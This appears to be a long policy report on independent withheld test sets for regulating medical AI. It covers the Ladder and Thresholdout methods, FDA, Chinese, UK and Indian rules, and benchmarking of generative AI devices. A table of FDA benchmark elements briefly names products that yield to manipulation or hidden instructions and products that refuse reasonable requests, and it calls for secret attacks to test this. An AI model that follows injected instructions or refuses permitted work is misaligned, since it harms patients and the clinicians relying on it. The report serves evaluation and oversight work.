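Pass-or-fail answers are much less useful to everyone else. A company that fails doesn't know what to fix, and a hospital can't tell a product with 91% sensitivity from one with 98%. A test holder could publish full results only for versions that go on sale, although competitors could then learn a little about the test set from those results.

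### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder algorithm as a compromise, in which a developer sees a new score only after a clear improvement:

1. The developer submits a version, and the test holder scores it privately.
2. The test holder compares the score with the best one it has released to that developer.
3. If the new score is higher by more than a set margin, the test holder rounds it to the nearest multiple of the margin and releases it. This becomes the new best score.
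4. Otherwise, the test holder repeats the old best score.

Under the Ladder method, the test holder releases a new score only if it beats the best earlier score by a set margin. With a margin of two points and a first score of 80%, the test holder can release at most ten more scores, however many versions the developer submits. The developer can't learn from small random differences because it never sees them. Raising the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 can make the error ten times as large when the test holder releases every score, but it raises the limit on the Ladder's error by only about 26%.

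The margin is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a form of the method that calculates it from the results. This method compares the new version with the previous best on the same patients and requires an improvement of more than one standard error of the difference. If the two versions disagree on 20 of 400 diseased patients, that standard error is about 1.1 percentage points. If the new version is right on 14 of the 20, its sensitivity is two points higher, and the test holder releases the score. If it is right on 12, the gain is one point, and the developer sees the old score again.

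In a test with 4,000 cases, an attack adapted to the Ladder gained no more than a developer would expect from picking the best of the same number of random submissions. The Ladder barely changed the rankings when Blum and Hardt applied it to the photo competition. But the Ladder doesn't remove the advantage of picking the best version, so a regulator would still have to allow for the number of attempts.

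The Ladder hides deterioration, which is a serious drawback for regulators. If an update lowered a product's sensitivity from 90% to 80%, the Ladder would report 90% again. The test holder would have to send the actual result to the regulator separately.

The Ladder is also weaker against a developer with several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of cases needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. A similar problem could arise if many companies shared their results.

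### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout ("holdout" is another word for a test set) lets developers ask many more questions by giving away almost nothing when a product performs as expected. Their algorithm, called Thresholdout, works as follows:

1. The test holder sets a tolerance, such as four percentage points, and a budget of corrections.
2. The developer submits a version, and the test holder calculates its score on both the training data and the withheld cases.
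3. The test holder compares the two scores, after adding a small random amount to the tolerance.
4. If the gap is within the tolerance, the developer receives the training score, which it already knew.
5. If the gap is larger, the developer receives the withheld score plus some random noise, and the test holder deducts one correction from the budget.
6. When the budget runs out, the test holder stops answering.

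For example, if a version scores 91% on the training data and 89% on the withheld cases, the answer will probably be 91%. If it scores only 80% on the withheld cases, the answer will be close to 80%, and the budget will shrink by one. A developer whose products rarely overfit can therefore ask very many questions.

The method relies on differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that no single record has much influence on the answers. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that this guarantee still holds, in a weaker form, when someone combines many answers and chooses each question based on the earlier answers. A developer can't fit a product closely to individual patients if no patient noticeably affects the answers.

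Dwork and colleagues also note that the developer can supply any estimate as the first score, not just one from training data. This suits a regulator, because a manufacturer could submit its claimed sensitivity and the test holder would confirm or correct it. However, a manufacturer could exaggerate by nearly the full tolerance without being corrected, so a claim of 88% might be accepted for a product with a true sensitivity of 85%.

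In the experiment with meaningless measurements, Thresholdout stopped the analyst from overfitting to the withheld data. In a second experiment, where 20 measurements weakly predicted the answer, the analyst still found a useful model. But these experiments used less noise than the proof requires. The proof calls for about 4.5 million withheld cases to answer 20 questions with a budget of one correction, an error of at most five points and 95% confidence. Later researchers improved on such guarantees, but *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* reports that even optimised versions beat simply using a fresh batch of cases for each round only when the dataset and the number of rounds are both very large. For a medical test set of ordinary size, the evidence that Thresholdout works has to come from simulations.

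### Extending the method to the AUC

FDA scientists have run such simulations. The original method applied to averages over individual cases, such as accuracy, but the AUC compares pairs of patients. Gossmann and colleagues extended some of the guarantees to the AUC, and a 2021 paper by Gossmann, Pezeshk, Wang and Sahiner developed the method further under the name ThresholdoutAUC. DIDSR, the FDA division that studies imaging and diagnostic software, published the code for their experiments as *ThresholdoutAUC*.

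The team ran each simulation 100 times, taking five types of model through 30 rounds of development with one fixed test set. In each round, the simulated developer chose the model with the best reported AUC. The reported figure was the ordinary AUC in one group of simulations and the ThresholdoutAUC result in another. A third group represented an ideal developer who knew from the start which variables were useful and had no need to choose among models.

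DIDSR reports that ThresholdoutAUC substantially reduced overfitting but made each result slightly more uncertain. The team also tried the method on detecting bleeding inside the skull in real CT scans of the head. In a 2019 talk described in *Working Out The Riddles Of Adaptive Machine Learning* (Borfitz, 2019), Gossmann said that the gap between the reported and true AUC was much narrower with Thresholdout than with unrestricted reuse. These results are encouraging for a service that helps companies during development, but less relevant to a final test before authorisation, where a regulator wants an exact score and can allow very few attempts.

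### Fresh draws and new cases

A test holder with a large collection can draw a new random sample for each test, as MIDRC plans to do. If the collection has 4,000 diseased patients and each test uses 400, two tests will share about 40 patients, so a change that happened to suit the first sample will mostly lose its advantage in the second. This protection fades as the samples overlap more, and twenty tests would use about 88% of these patients at least once.

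However, fresh samples make it easier to succeed through repeated attempts. The same software normally gets the same score every time on a fixed test set, but its score can vary when each test uses a new sample. A company could then submit identical software 20 times and expect its best score to be about three points too high. A test holder that uses fresh samples should therefore limit attempts or report the average score across all of them.

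Fresh samples also make products harder to compare. If two products with a sensitivity of 85% are tested on different groups of 400 patients, the standard error of the difference in measured sensitivity is about 2.5 points. If both are tested on the same 400 patients and their errors have a correlation of 0.75, it is about 1.3 points.

The most dependable remedy is to retire cases after a certain number of uses and replace them with new ones. Developers gain nothing by tuning to a retired case, and new cases also reflect changes in scanners and patients. But replacing cases is expensive, especially for rare diseases, unless hospitals can search for confirmed cases. Scores from different years are also not comparable if the new cases are easier or harder. A test holder that has kept earlier products can run them on the new cases to measure the difference.

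### The FDA's conditions for reusing test data

The FDA has published conditions for reusing test data in its 2022 guidance on computer-assisted detection, which covers software that marks suspicious areas on radiology images. The conditions are recommendations for manufacturers that reuse their own test data, but a test holder could adopt them too. The agency discourages reuse and prefers newly acquired cases. A company that wants to reuse data should show that doing so doesn't unreasonably bias the results, and the FDA recommends these controls:

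| Control | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Draw test cases at random from a larger database that grows over time | Reduce the overlap between tests |
| Retire cases from outdated equipment or imaging methods | Keep the test close to current practice |
| Set a small, fixed limit on the uses of each case | Stop wear before it becomes serious |
| Keep developers away from the data and give them only summary results | Prevent tuning to individual cases or small groups |
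| Log each use, with the person, test conditions and results | Let a reviewer reconstruct how often the company used the data |

The company should also keep an audit trail showing that it finalised each algorithm before the test. The trail has to include results that the company never reported to the agency, because a reviewer needs them to account for the chance that a reported score is the best of many attempts. The guidance sets no numerical limit on uses of the test set, and none of the controls adds noise to the scores.

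Companies update their products, so the question of reusing a test set keeps coming up. In *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a companion guidance on reader studies, the FDA says it may consider an algorithm modified even if only its training data or parameters have changed. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) addresses the statistics of testing a series of such changes on the same data.

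The FDA also asks companies that reuse data to report results separately for old and new cases. If a product does noticeably better on the old cases, the company may have tuned it to them. This check is sensible but weak for small test sets, and the agency partly acknowledges this by warning that the confidence intervals will be wider. With 300 old and 100 new diseased patients and a sensitivity of 85%, the difference in sensitivity between the two groups has a standard error of about four percentage points, so a reviewer could not reliably distinguish a three-point gain from chance.

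## What a benchmark report would contain and how a regulator could use it

A sensitivity of 88% means little to a regulator who doesn't know which version of the product the test holder ran, on which patients, or how many versions the company had tried before. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers and the NHS on screening programmes, funded *Recommendations for the development and use of imaging test sets* (Chalkidou, Shokraneh and colleagues, 2022), which sets out 15 principles based on a literature review and consultation with the committee's AI group. These principles cover most of what a benchmark report should contain.

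### The contents of a usable report

| Item | Why a regulator needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact product version, settings and hash | The results may not hold for any other version |
| Intended use tested | A company may market the product for other patients, users or equipment |
| Case mix, and how the test holder chose the cases | Sensitivity and specificity depend on the patients |
| Reference standard | Wrong answers can penalise a good product or hide a bad one |
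| Threshold, fixed before the test | A company can fit a later threshold to the test cases |
| Counts of right and wrong results, with confidence intervals | A small test can give a high score by luck |
| Results by subgroup | A good average can hide a group for whom the product works badly |
| Cases the product couldn't analyse | Leaving them out can raise the score |
| Earlier attempts by the same company | The best of many scores is too high on average |

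The intended use affects which cases the test needs. In breast screening, an AI product might look for cancers that a human reader has missed. Chalkidou and colleagues would test it on interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. If the product will replace the reader, the test set needs both the cancers that readers found and the ones they missed. If it included only the cancers they found, readers would score 100% by definition, and no product could beat them. A report on one use therefore doesn't support a claim about the other, even if the software is the same.

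Chalkidou and colleagues want test holders to select patients consecutively or at random. Picking a fixed number of clearly ill and clearly healthy people leaves out the difficult patients in between, which can inflate both sensitivity and specificity. For rare diseases, they suggest a compromise of taking every diseased patient from a consecutive series and a random sample of the others. The report should also give the patients' age, sex, race, ethnicity and socioeconomic status. If hospitals can't release these details for individuals, they can supply summary figures.

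A regulator can judge the reference standard only if it knows which readers set it and how often they agreed. *Reproducible Reporting of the Collection and Evaluation of Annotations* (Elfer, Gardecki and colleagues, 2024) recommends reporting the readers' qualifications, how the organisers recruited them, and any relationship they had with the developer. Chalkidou and colleagues advise test holders against dropping cases on which the readers disagreed, because the remaining cases would be easier than those in a clinic.

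The right threshold depends on what the product is for. Software that sorts eye photographs before people grade them needs high sensitivity, because people may never look at the photographs it passes as healthy. The report should give how many diseased and how many healthy patients the product flagged and didn't flag at that threshold, so a reviewer can recalculate the results. It should also give predictive values at the prevalence in the screening programme. Chalkidou and colleagues consider the AUC less useful here, because it doesn't show how the product performs at the threshold a clinic would use.

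A product's rejection rate is easier to interpret next to the rate of unusable images in ordinary practice. The UK breast screening programme expects to recall fewer than 0.7% of women for technical reasons, and the eye screening programme allows 2% to 4% of images to be ungradable. But hospital archives often keep only the final image, after staff have retaken the bad ones, so a product may reject fewer images in a test on archived cases than it would in a clinic.

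### Reading the results

Suppose that a regulator requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity to exceed 85%. The test holder runs a product on 300 diseased patients, and it finds 264 of them, or 88%. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.88, n = 300 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from about 84% to 91%, so the product misses the requirement. It would have passed if it had found four more patients, for a total of 268.

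This result means that the test hasn't ruled out a sensitivity below 85%, not that the product's sensitivity is below 85%. A product with a true sensitivity of 90% would fail the same test about three times in ten. The regulator can make such failures rarer by using more patients or by accepting weaker proof. With the 95% interval, a product with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% has about a 2.5% chance of passing. If the regulator will tolerate a 5% chance, the pass mark falls from 268 to 266.

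The rule for counting rejected images can decide whether a product passes. Suppose the 36 missed patients include 12 whose images the product rejected. If the test holder leaves those 12 out, the product found 264 of 288 patients, or 92%. The interval then runs from about 88% to 94%, and the product passes comfortably. The regulator therefore has to set the rule before anyone sees the results.

Results for subgroups are much less precise. Suppose that 40 of the 300 patients are aged 75 or over, and the product finds 34 of them, or 85%, with a 95% interval from about 71% to 93%. It finds 230 of the other 260, or 88%. The product could be seriously worse in older patients or slightly better, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 15 points worse to 8 points better. For the lower end of the older group's interval to meet the 85% requirement, the product would have to find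 at least 39 of the 40.

Looking at many small groups also produces false alarms. If a product works equally well in every group and a reviewer makes ten independent comparisons, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look statistically significant. A regulator should choose the subgroups that matter most in advance and make sure the test set has enough patients in each.

### How much weight a regulator could give the report

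A manufacturer could attach a benchmark report to its submission as supporting evidence alongside its own study. This requires no change in the law, but companies might attach only the good reports. Every 510(k) includes a truthfulness statement in which the company states that it has omitted no material fact, and a bad benchmark result is arguably a material fact. The company could reply that the result wasn't material because the test cases didn't match its intended use. The FDA could avoid this argument if test holders sent it a list of every test they had run.

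Reviewers could also use the report to check the company's own study. Suppose the AI detected 140 of 150 diseased patients (93%) in the company's study and 88% in the benchmark. The 95% interval for this five-point gap runs from about zero to 11 points, so chance could explain it. Even a larger gap might come from a different case mix, which a reviewer can adjust for if both studies give results by disease stage. The FDA could not routinely demand a benchmark test for this purpose without a reason. In a 510(k), the law limits the agency to requesting information it needs for the decision and requires it to consider the least burdensome way of getting it.

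A comparison with an authorised product fits the 510(k) particularly well, because that route already rests on comparison with a predicate. The regulator has to decide how much worse the new product may be, which statisticians call the non-inferiority margin. Suppose that the new product finds 264 of the 300 patients and the predicate finds 267. Twelve patients were found only by the new product and 15 only by the predicate:

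| Same 300 patients | Predicate found | Predicate missed |
|---|---|---|
| New product found | 252 | 12 |
| New product missed | 15 | 21 |

The new product's sensitivity is one point lower than the other product's, with a 95% interval from about 4.4 points lower to 2.4 points higher. It would pass with a margin of five points but not with a margin of three. If the test holder had run the two products on separate groups of 300 patients, the interval would have extended to about six points lower, and the new product would have failed with either margin.

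This use has two drawbacks. The test holder needs a working copy of the predicate, which usually belongs to a competitor. Small losses can also add up if each new product becomes the predicate for the next. Five successive losses of two percentage points would lower sensitivity by ten points, even though each product might have passed its comparison. The test holder could prevent this by also comparing each new product with the original predicate.

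A fixed performance threshold avoids both drawbacks. The FDA can set special controls for a type of class II device, and these can include performance standards. It also lets manufacturers of some well-understood devices meet FDA performance criteria instead of comparing their product directly with a predicate. But a threshold makes sense only for a particular set of cases. In the earlier example, case mix alone moved a product's sensitivity from 90% to 80%, so the same software could pass or fail an 85% threshold. The regulator would have to adjust the threshold whenever new cases made the test easier or harder. It would also need a threshold for specificity, or a company could pass with software that flags almost everyone.

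The report would carry even more weight if the benchmark replaced part of the company's study. It could replace the standalone accuracy test, but usually not the reader study. The regulator would have to agree beforehand that the cases match the intended use and that the reference standard is good enough. The test set would also need enough patients to support every claim the company wants to make, since there would be no second study to supply missing evidence.

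A regulator could use the benchmark to retest a product after updates for as long as it stays on the market. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally needs a new 510(k), unless the FDA has already authorised it in a predetermined change control plan. Such a plan lists the changes a company expects to make and the tests each new version has to pass, which could include a withheld test. However, a company that updates its product four times a year would use the test set 20 times in five years, so the test holder would need a steady supply of new cases.

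The rules on updates are less settled in the UK. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes a programme in which the regulator works with developers on unresolved questions. One developer, Panakeia, compared two versions of its software for analysing slides of bowel tissue and found that the newer one performed better, with no change in intended use or risk. Current guidance doesn't make clear whether such an update counts as a significant change. Draft UK regulations would allow change control plans, but not for general laboratory diagnostics like Panakeia's.

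### China's rules for third-party test databases

China has had specific rules on this since July 2019, when its regulator issued the *Review Key Points for Deep Learning-Assisted Decision-Making Medical Device Software*. Manufacturers may use a third party's database to evaluate an algorithm. They may also use it for validation, the stage at which they show that the finished software meets users' needs, if the database meets six conditions:

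| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Authority | A leading clinical institution helps to create the database, and experienced clinicians label the cases and settle disagreements |
| Scientific soundness | The sample size rests on a statistical calculation, the cases match the real pattern of disease, and each test uses a proportional random sample |
| Standardisation | The database has documented, traceable quality controls for both the data and the testing |
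| Diversity | The cases come from several hospitals, and may include some designed to confuse the software |
| Closure | The data and the testing stay closed, and the database holds far more cases than one test uses |
| Renewal | The database regularly replaces a share of its cases, and the old ones can go into a public collection |

The last two conditions address the wear described in the previous section but don't specify how large the database should be or how often to replace cases. Public databases don't meet the closure condition, so manufacturers can use them to evaluate an algorithm but not as the official validation test.

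The rules treat testing on a third-party database as a special kind of retrospective study. A retrospective study can replace a clinical trial for low- and medium-risk software. High-risk software, which usually includes products that screen pathology images, generally needs a trial, and a retrospective study can then only help to plan or supplement it, for example when patients in a rare subgroup would take too long to recruit.

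The 2019 rules also use test results to decide which updates need approval. An update that only adds training data counts as major if the algorithm's performance differs from the approved result by a statistically significant amount. This makes the decision depend on the size of the test set. Suppose a test set has 300 diseased patients, and the new version misses 14 whom the old one found but finds six whom the old one missed. Sensitivity has fallen by 2.7 percentage points, but the change isn't statistically significant. With 3,000 diseased patients and ten times as many disagreements between the versions, a fall of one point would be significant. The MHRA found a similar problem in the AI Airlock and advises manufacturers to justify their thresholds on clinical as well as statistical grounds.

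Chinese researchers have built official test sets to make products easier to compare. *Development and Application of a Standardized Testset* explains that manufacturers mostly ran their own tests, with different measures and data. *Practice toward standardized performance testing of computer-aided detection algorithms for pulmonary nodule* describes similar work on lung nodules. It warns against treating algorithm competitions as evidence for regulators, partly because the training and test cases may come from the same dataset. In 2024 China's regulator issued YY/T 1949-2024, its first quality standard for datasets on a specific disease, diabetic retinopathy, according to an article on the standard.

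In a June 2025 announcement, China's device regulator said it would "explore and improve" the requirements for testing products on evaluation databases (National Medical Products Administration, 2025). It also promised research on standard datasets and simpler registration for updates that improve performance without changing the core algorithm. The 2019 rules allow manufacturers to use a third-party database but don't require it, so a company can still rely on other evidence.

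### The FDA's route for qualifying test data

The FDA can qualify a "medical device development tool", such as a measurement method or a computer model, for a stated purpose. Its reviewers then accept the tool for that purpose without asking each manufacturer to prove again that the tool is suitable. If a withheld test set were qualified, companies wouldn't have to defend its cases and reference standard in every submission. Qualification applies only to the tool, so a product could still do badly on a qualified test set.

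The pathology project mentioned earlier is an attempt to qualify a dataset in this way. The task is to estimate the density of certain immune cells around triple-negative breast cancers, which helps predict survival. The pilot study ran from February 2020 to May 2021. According to an FDA poster, it covered 640 regions, ten on each of 64 slides. The team used whatever slides were convenient, with no further information about the patients, because it mainly wanted to measure how much pathologists disagree.

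The main study began in June 2023, more than three years after the pilot, which gives some idea of how long it takes to build a reference standard for a single task. Elfer and colleagues write that developers will be able to test their models on the finished dataset, under controls that track and limit its use so that they can't train on it. The FDA's project page describes the team as "pursuing" qualification.

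Qualifying a fixed dataset also conflicts with the need to replace its cases, because every new batch could require another FDA review. It might work better to qualify the procedure for finding patients, setting the reference standard and retiring old cases. The test holder could then renew the set without a new review each time, as long as it followed the procedure and the FDA could audit it.

### Plans in the UK, the EU and India

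In the AI Airlock, the MHRA concluded that a benchmarking dataset for regulatory assessment must be independent of the manufacturer's development process. Panakeia proposed a framework for a national reference dataset with seven parts: fit with the intended use, the reference standard, variation between laboratories, borderline cases, patient demographics, statistical design and governance. Workshop participants did not settle who would own and maintain the dataset, who could access it, or how patients could opt out.

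The MHRA also warned that a national dataset could become outdated, and that developers could overfit to it if they used it for both development and assessment. It added that a national benchmark might not replace local testing before a hospital starts to use a product. None of the programme's 31 recommendations is to build the dataset.

Another product in the programme shows why the choice of reference standard could be contentious. Octopath's software reportedly found 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did, and molecular staining suggested that many of the extra cells were really dividing. A benchmark that used the pathologists' counts as the right answer would count the extra cells as errors. A test holder could use staining as the reference standard instead, but would first have to collect stained samples.

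The work by Chalkidou and colleagues is closer to practical use, but it comes from a body that advises on screening programmes, not one that authorises products. Screening may be an easier place to start, because a programme can refuse to buy a product that did badly on its test, even if the product is legally on sale. In the EU, a network called TEF-Health offers developers shared testing facilities with standard protocols, according to Amador. A manufacturer could include the results in its file, but the notified body would still have to decide how much weight to give them.

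India's health minister launched BODH, the Benchmarking Open Data Platform for Health AI, on 17 February 2026, according to Ashoka University's *A National Strategy Takes Shape* (2026). The Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur developed it with the National Health Authority, a government agency. India's Press Information Bureau describes it as a way to test and validate health AI before large-scale deployment. In May, the head of the authority said BODH would evaluate models on diverse Indian datasets, according to Rediff's *How India Is Leading The Way In Health AI Benchmarking* (2026), which described the platform as still in development. It also aims to improve how AI handles claims under the government's health insurance scheme, a different task from diagnosing patients.

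BODH appears to have little legal weight so far. IMPRI's *SAHI and BODH* describes the national strategy launched alongside it as a guiding document, not a law. Millennium Post's *Health Minister JP Nadda launches BODH AI at India AI Impact Summit* reports the institute's director as saying that developers can also use the platform to train models on hospital data without seeing the records. This protects patients' privacy but doesn't prevent leakage, because a model can learn from records that its developer never sees. A regulator could rely on BODH's results only if the platform kept its test patients out of all training.

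### Obermeyer's proposal to Congress

A proposal from December 2025 would give independent tests much more influence in the United States. In *Lowering the Cost of Healthcare*, written testimony to a House committee, Obermeyer (2025), a physician and researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that the FDA should judge AI mainly by how accurately it predicts what it claims to predict, measured on representative data that the product has never seen. The agency could build the capacity to run these tests itself or work with professional societies. Obermeyer said the current process costs nearly $1 million and takes months or years.

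Obermeyer also asked Congress to exempt all predictive AI from ordinary device regulation if it meets performance and safety standards based on its risk. Obermeyer noted that under current law, software that makes a prediction from a heart tracing counts as a device, but software that makes the same prediction from laboratory results can be exempt.

The narrower proposal is sound in principle, since it would require the independence that company tests often lack. But Obermeyer's claim that AI is "quite easy to regulate" is too optimistic. It applies better to software that predicts a recorded event, such as a death, than to software that looks for a faint nodule on which experts disagree. Obermeyer also wants the test data to represent the whole population, which would not suit a product with a narrower intended use. In a footnote to the testimony, Obermeyer acknowledges that accuracy tests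 can't show how a product affects patients' health, and that measuring this effect requires a randomised trial.

The exemption is riskier because device law covers much more than accuracy before sale. It requires manufacturers to investigate complaints, report serious injuries and control how they change their products. A benchmark report can't replace these duties, so Congress would have to write similar ones into the new safety standards. Obermeyer doesn't specify what those standards would contain.

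Obermeyer also has a financial interest in the outcome, which the testimony discloses. Obermeyer co-founded Dandelion Health, which builds health datasets for AI research and commercial development and is working with the American Heart Association to evaluate AI for heart disease. If the FDA relied on such tests, Dandelion could gain customers. Dandelion would also have to show that none of its test patients appeared in the data it provided to developers.

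## Withheld tests for generative AI products

Most of the products described so far take in an image and return a score or a mark. Generative AI produces new text, images or other content, and companies now use it in products that answer patients' questions or advise clinicians. Many of these products run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company trained. A test holder can still keep the test cases secret, but running the test and grading the answers are both harder.

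### What changes when a product answers in free text

If a patient's description of chest pain contains ten details, and each can be phrased in three ways, a chatbot could receive 3¹⁰, or 59,049, versions of the same case. Regulators usually rely on tests with a representative sample of inputs. For generative AI, the FDA has acknowledged that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

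Conversations add another difficulty because what the patient says next depends on the product's last reply. Instead of a fixed list of questions, the test holder needs a simulated patient, played by an actor or another AI model, who follows a script and reveals some facts only when asked. A product that doesn't ask about medicines, for example, will have to advise without knowing that the patient takes a blood thinner. It is fair to test whether a product asks, but the simulated patient may also word its replies differently each time, so some of the difference between two products will be due to chance.

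The product's own answers can vary too, even when the input is identical. Suppose that two products each give a safe answer 90% of the time. One is always right on 90% of the cases and always wrong on the rest, while the other has a 90% chance of being right on every case:

| | Always right or always wrong | 90% chance on every case |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 90% | 90% |
| Cases answered safely in all of five runs | 90% | 59% |
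| Standard error with 300 cases, one run each | 1.7 points | 1.7 points |
| Standard error with 300 cases, five runs each | 1.7 points | 0.8 points |

The average doesn't show how consistent a product's answers are, which matters for safety. A manufacturer can look for a pattern in the failures of the more consistent product and perhaps warn users about it, but the less consistent product could fail any patient. A benchmark report should therefore give the results of repeated runs as well as the average. Repeated runs can't replace more cases, however, because they make the average more precise only for a product whose answers vary.

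Some manufacturers avoid part of the problem by limiting what the generative model does. UpDoc, which the FDA cleared through the 510(k) route in December 2025, uses a language model for the conversation with a fixed protocol underneath, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). A test holder could check such a protocol with an ordinary list of inputs and correct outputs, and would need the newer methods only for the conversation.

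### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA set out its early thinking on 18 August 2026 in a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is not guidance, even in draft. The accompanying web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the agency isn't proposing any policy change or telling companies what evidence to submit. The agency also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to do what the paper describes.

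A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the responses would inform future guidance, but this could take a long time. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance came years later. But the agency approved the first predetermined change control plans in 2020, long before it had guidance on them. A company could similarly propose an independent test in its own submission without waiting for a general policy.

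The FDA is considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify. A product would first go through benchmarking, meaning standardised tests without patients, and then through clinical confirmation, which checks how it performs in real or realistic use. The agency would judge the product as the manufacturer has set it up for users, not the foundation model alone. This is sensible because a high score for the foundation model is weak evidence of how well the product will perform. The manufacturer adds instructions, reference documents, safety filters and a user interface, and any of these can make the answers better or worse.

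The amount of testing would depend on the risk, which the FDA would judge by how independently the product acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics gives suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy as a low-risk example and advising a patient with chest pain whether to go to hospital as a high-risk one, although both are only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make such advice less directive. Covington notes that the agency doesn't specify how much evidence it would expect at each level of risk.

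### The ten elements of benchmarking

The FDA lists ten elements that a benchmark could cover, and a product would need only those that suit its intended use and risk. The first two columns below follow Innolitics' account of the paper. The third lists what a test holder would probably need for each element and does not come from the FDA.

| Element | What the test would look for | What a test holder would need |
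|---|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Sending patients to urgent care too late or too readily, and false reassurance | Simulated conversations in which symptoms get worse |
| Staying within scope | Yielding to manipulation or hidden instructions, drifting off task, and refusing reasonable requests | Secret attacks, renewed often |
| Handling uncertainty | False confidence on disputed or outdated information | Questions without a settled answer, and expert graders |
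| Clinical knowledge | Errors on guidelines, drug interactions and special groups of patients | Answers that experts revise when guidelines change |
| Gathering information | Missing follow-up questions, and settling on a diagnosis too early | Simulated patients who give details only when asked |
| Calculation | Wrong doses or unit conversions, and accepting implausible values | Numerical questions that a computer can mark |
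| Communication | Unclear or coercive language, lack of empathy, and encouraging overreliance | Human raters, ideally including patients |
| Robustness | Answers that change with repetition, wording or the order of the facts | Several versions of each case, each run several times |
| Subgroup performance | Worse results for some demographic groups, dialects, accents or levels of literacy | The same cases in different voices and styles |
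| Acting through other software | Unsafe plans, unnoticed tool errors, and irreversible steps without human approval | A mock records system with deliberate faults |

Calculation is the element closest to an ordinary withheld test, since each question has one right answer. Several other elements require the test holder to build and maintain a simulation, which must be the same for every product and kept as secret as the cases. A developer who knew exactly when a simulated patient would reveal a symptom could tune the product to ask for it.

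A regulator would also have to decide how to combine the elements. If a good product has a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only about a 60% chance of passing them all. Averaging the scores would avoid this, but a high score for a pleasant manner could then offset missed emergencies. It would be safer to set separate pass marks for the few elements where failure is most dangerous and report the other scores without one.

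Dangerous answers may also be rare, which makes large tests necessary. If a product gives no dangerous answers in 300 independent conversations, the regulator can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 conversations without a dangerous answer. A test holder can run that many simulated conversations quickly, but somebody has to grade them.

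### Clinical confirmation

Innolitics lists five forms of clinical confirmation, from least to most rigorous: running the product on past patient inputs; "shadow deployment", in which the product runs in a live clinic but nobody sees its answers; conversations with trained actors; clinicians' judgements of its output on real cases; and a prospective study. The FDA suggests that not every product would need a prospective study.

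A test holder could provide past patient inputs much as it provides X-rays today, but old records don't show how a patient would have answered a different question. They are therefore better for testing a product that summarises records than one that interviews patients.

The FDA also asks what standard the answers should meet when no single answer is correct. It suggests the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the performance of "a median clinician in practice". The choice could decide whether a product passes. For example, if the panel's advice were unsafe in 2% of the test cases and the median clinician's in 6%, a product with a rate of 4% would fail against the panel but pass against the median clinician. According to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, the FDA also asks whether to compare some products with the care a patient would otherwise get, which might be a delayed appointment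 or no care.

Lenz (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Regulating a Moving Target*, a post on the FDA Law Blog. A manufacturer normally derives its pass marks from a specification of what the device should do, but the FDA doesn't discuss how to write one for a product whose outputs vary. Lenz suggests that the agency should have dealt with this before discussing risk and tests. An independent test holder would face the same problem, since it can't set a pass mark until somebody has defined acceptable performance.

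### Public tests in the training data

A withheld test set is especially useful for generative AI because foundation models learn from enormous collections of text, which may include published medical tests and their answers. This kind of leakage is usually called contamination. The manufacturer of an X-ray product usually knows which images it used for training, but a company that builds on somebody else's foundation model may have no way to find out what text the model was trained on, so contamination can happen without the company knowing.

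Suppose that a product would answer 80% of unseen questions correctly, but 30% of the questions in a public test were in its training data and it remembers all those answers:

score = (30% × 100%) + (70% × 80%) = 86%

A tester can look for contamination by writing new questions of similar difficulty and comparing scores on the old and new sets. With 500 questions in each set, the standard error of the difference is about 2.4 points, so a six-point gap would be hard to explain by chance. But a two-point gap could easily go unnoticed, and the new questions are never exactly as hard as the old ones.

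The FDA names contamination as one of three weaknesses of public tests. Another is saturation, when most products score so high that the test no longer separates them. Two products that score 97% and 99% on 200 questions differ by only four answers. The third is that public tests may not represent the patients and tasks a product is intended for. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) describes benchmarks as practical for comparing many models but notes that they typically use short-answer or multiple-choice questions. An early version of ChatGPT had scored high enough to pass the US medical licensing exam by 2023, according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). Its score didn't show whether it would ask a patient the right questions.

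Withholding the cases prevents only contamination. A secret test can still be too easy, or consist of exam questions that no patient would ask. A test holder therefore needs a supply of new, harder cases, preferably based on what patients and clinicians actually type.

### Whether third parties could hold the test cases

In its discussion paper, the FDA asks whether qualified independent organisations could maintain the evaluation datasets, which is the paper's most important question for withheld testing. Wilson Sonsini calls these datasets "sequestered", meaning withheld. The FDA also asks whether third parties could run or assess parts of the testing, provide expert graders, develop tools for the agency to qualify, or write standards for it to recognise. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the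 agency is considering third parties for benchmarking and grading.

Different organisations could fill these roles. For example, a university could keep the cases, a laboratory run the products and a medical society supply the graders. Separating the roles would make it harder for any one body to favour a product, although more people would have access to the cases. The FDA is only asking about these arrangements, and it is also considering tests that manufacturers develop for their own products. If it accepted those on equal terms with independent ones, companies could keep choosing their own cases.

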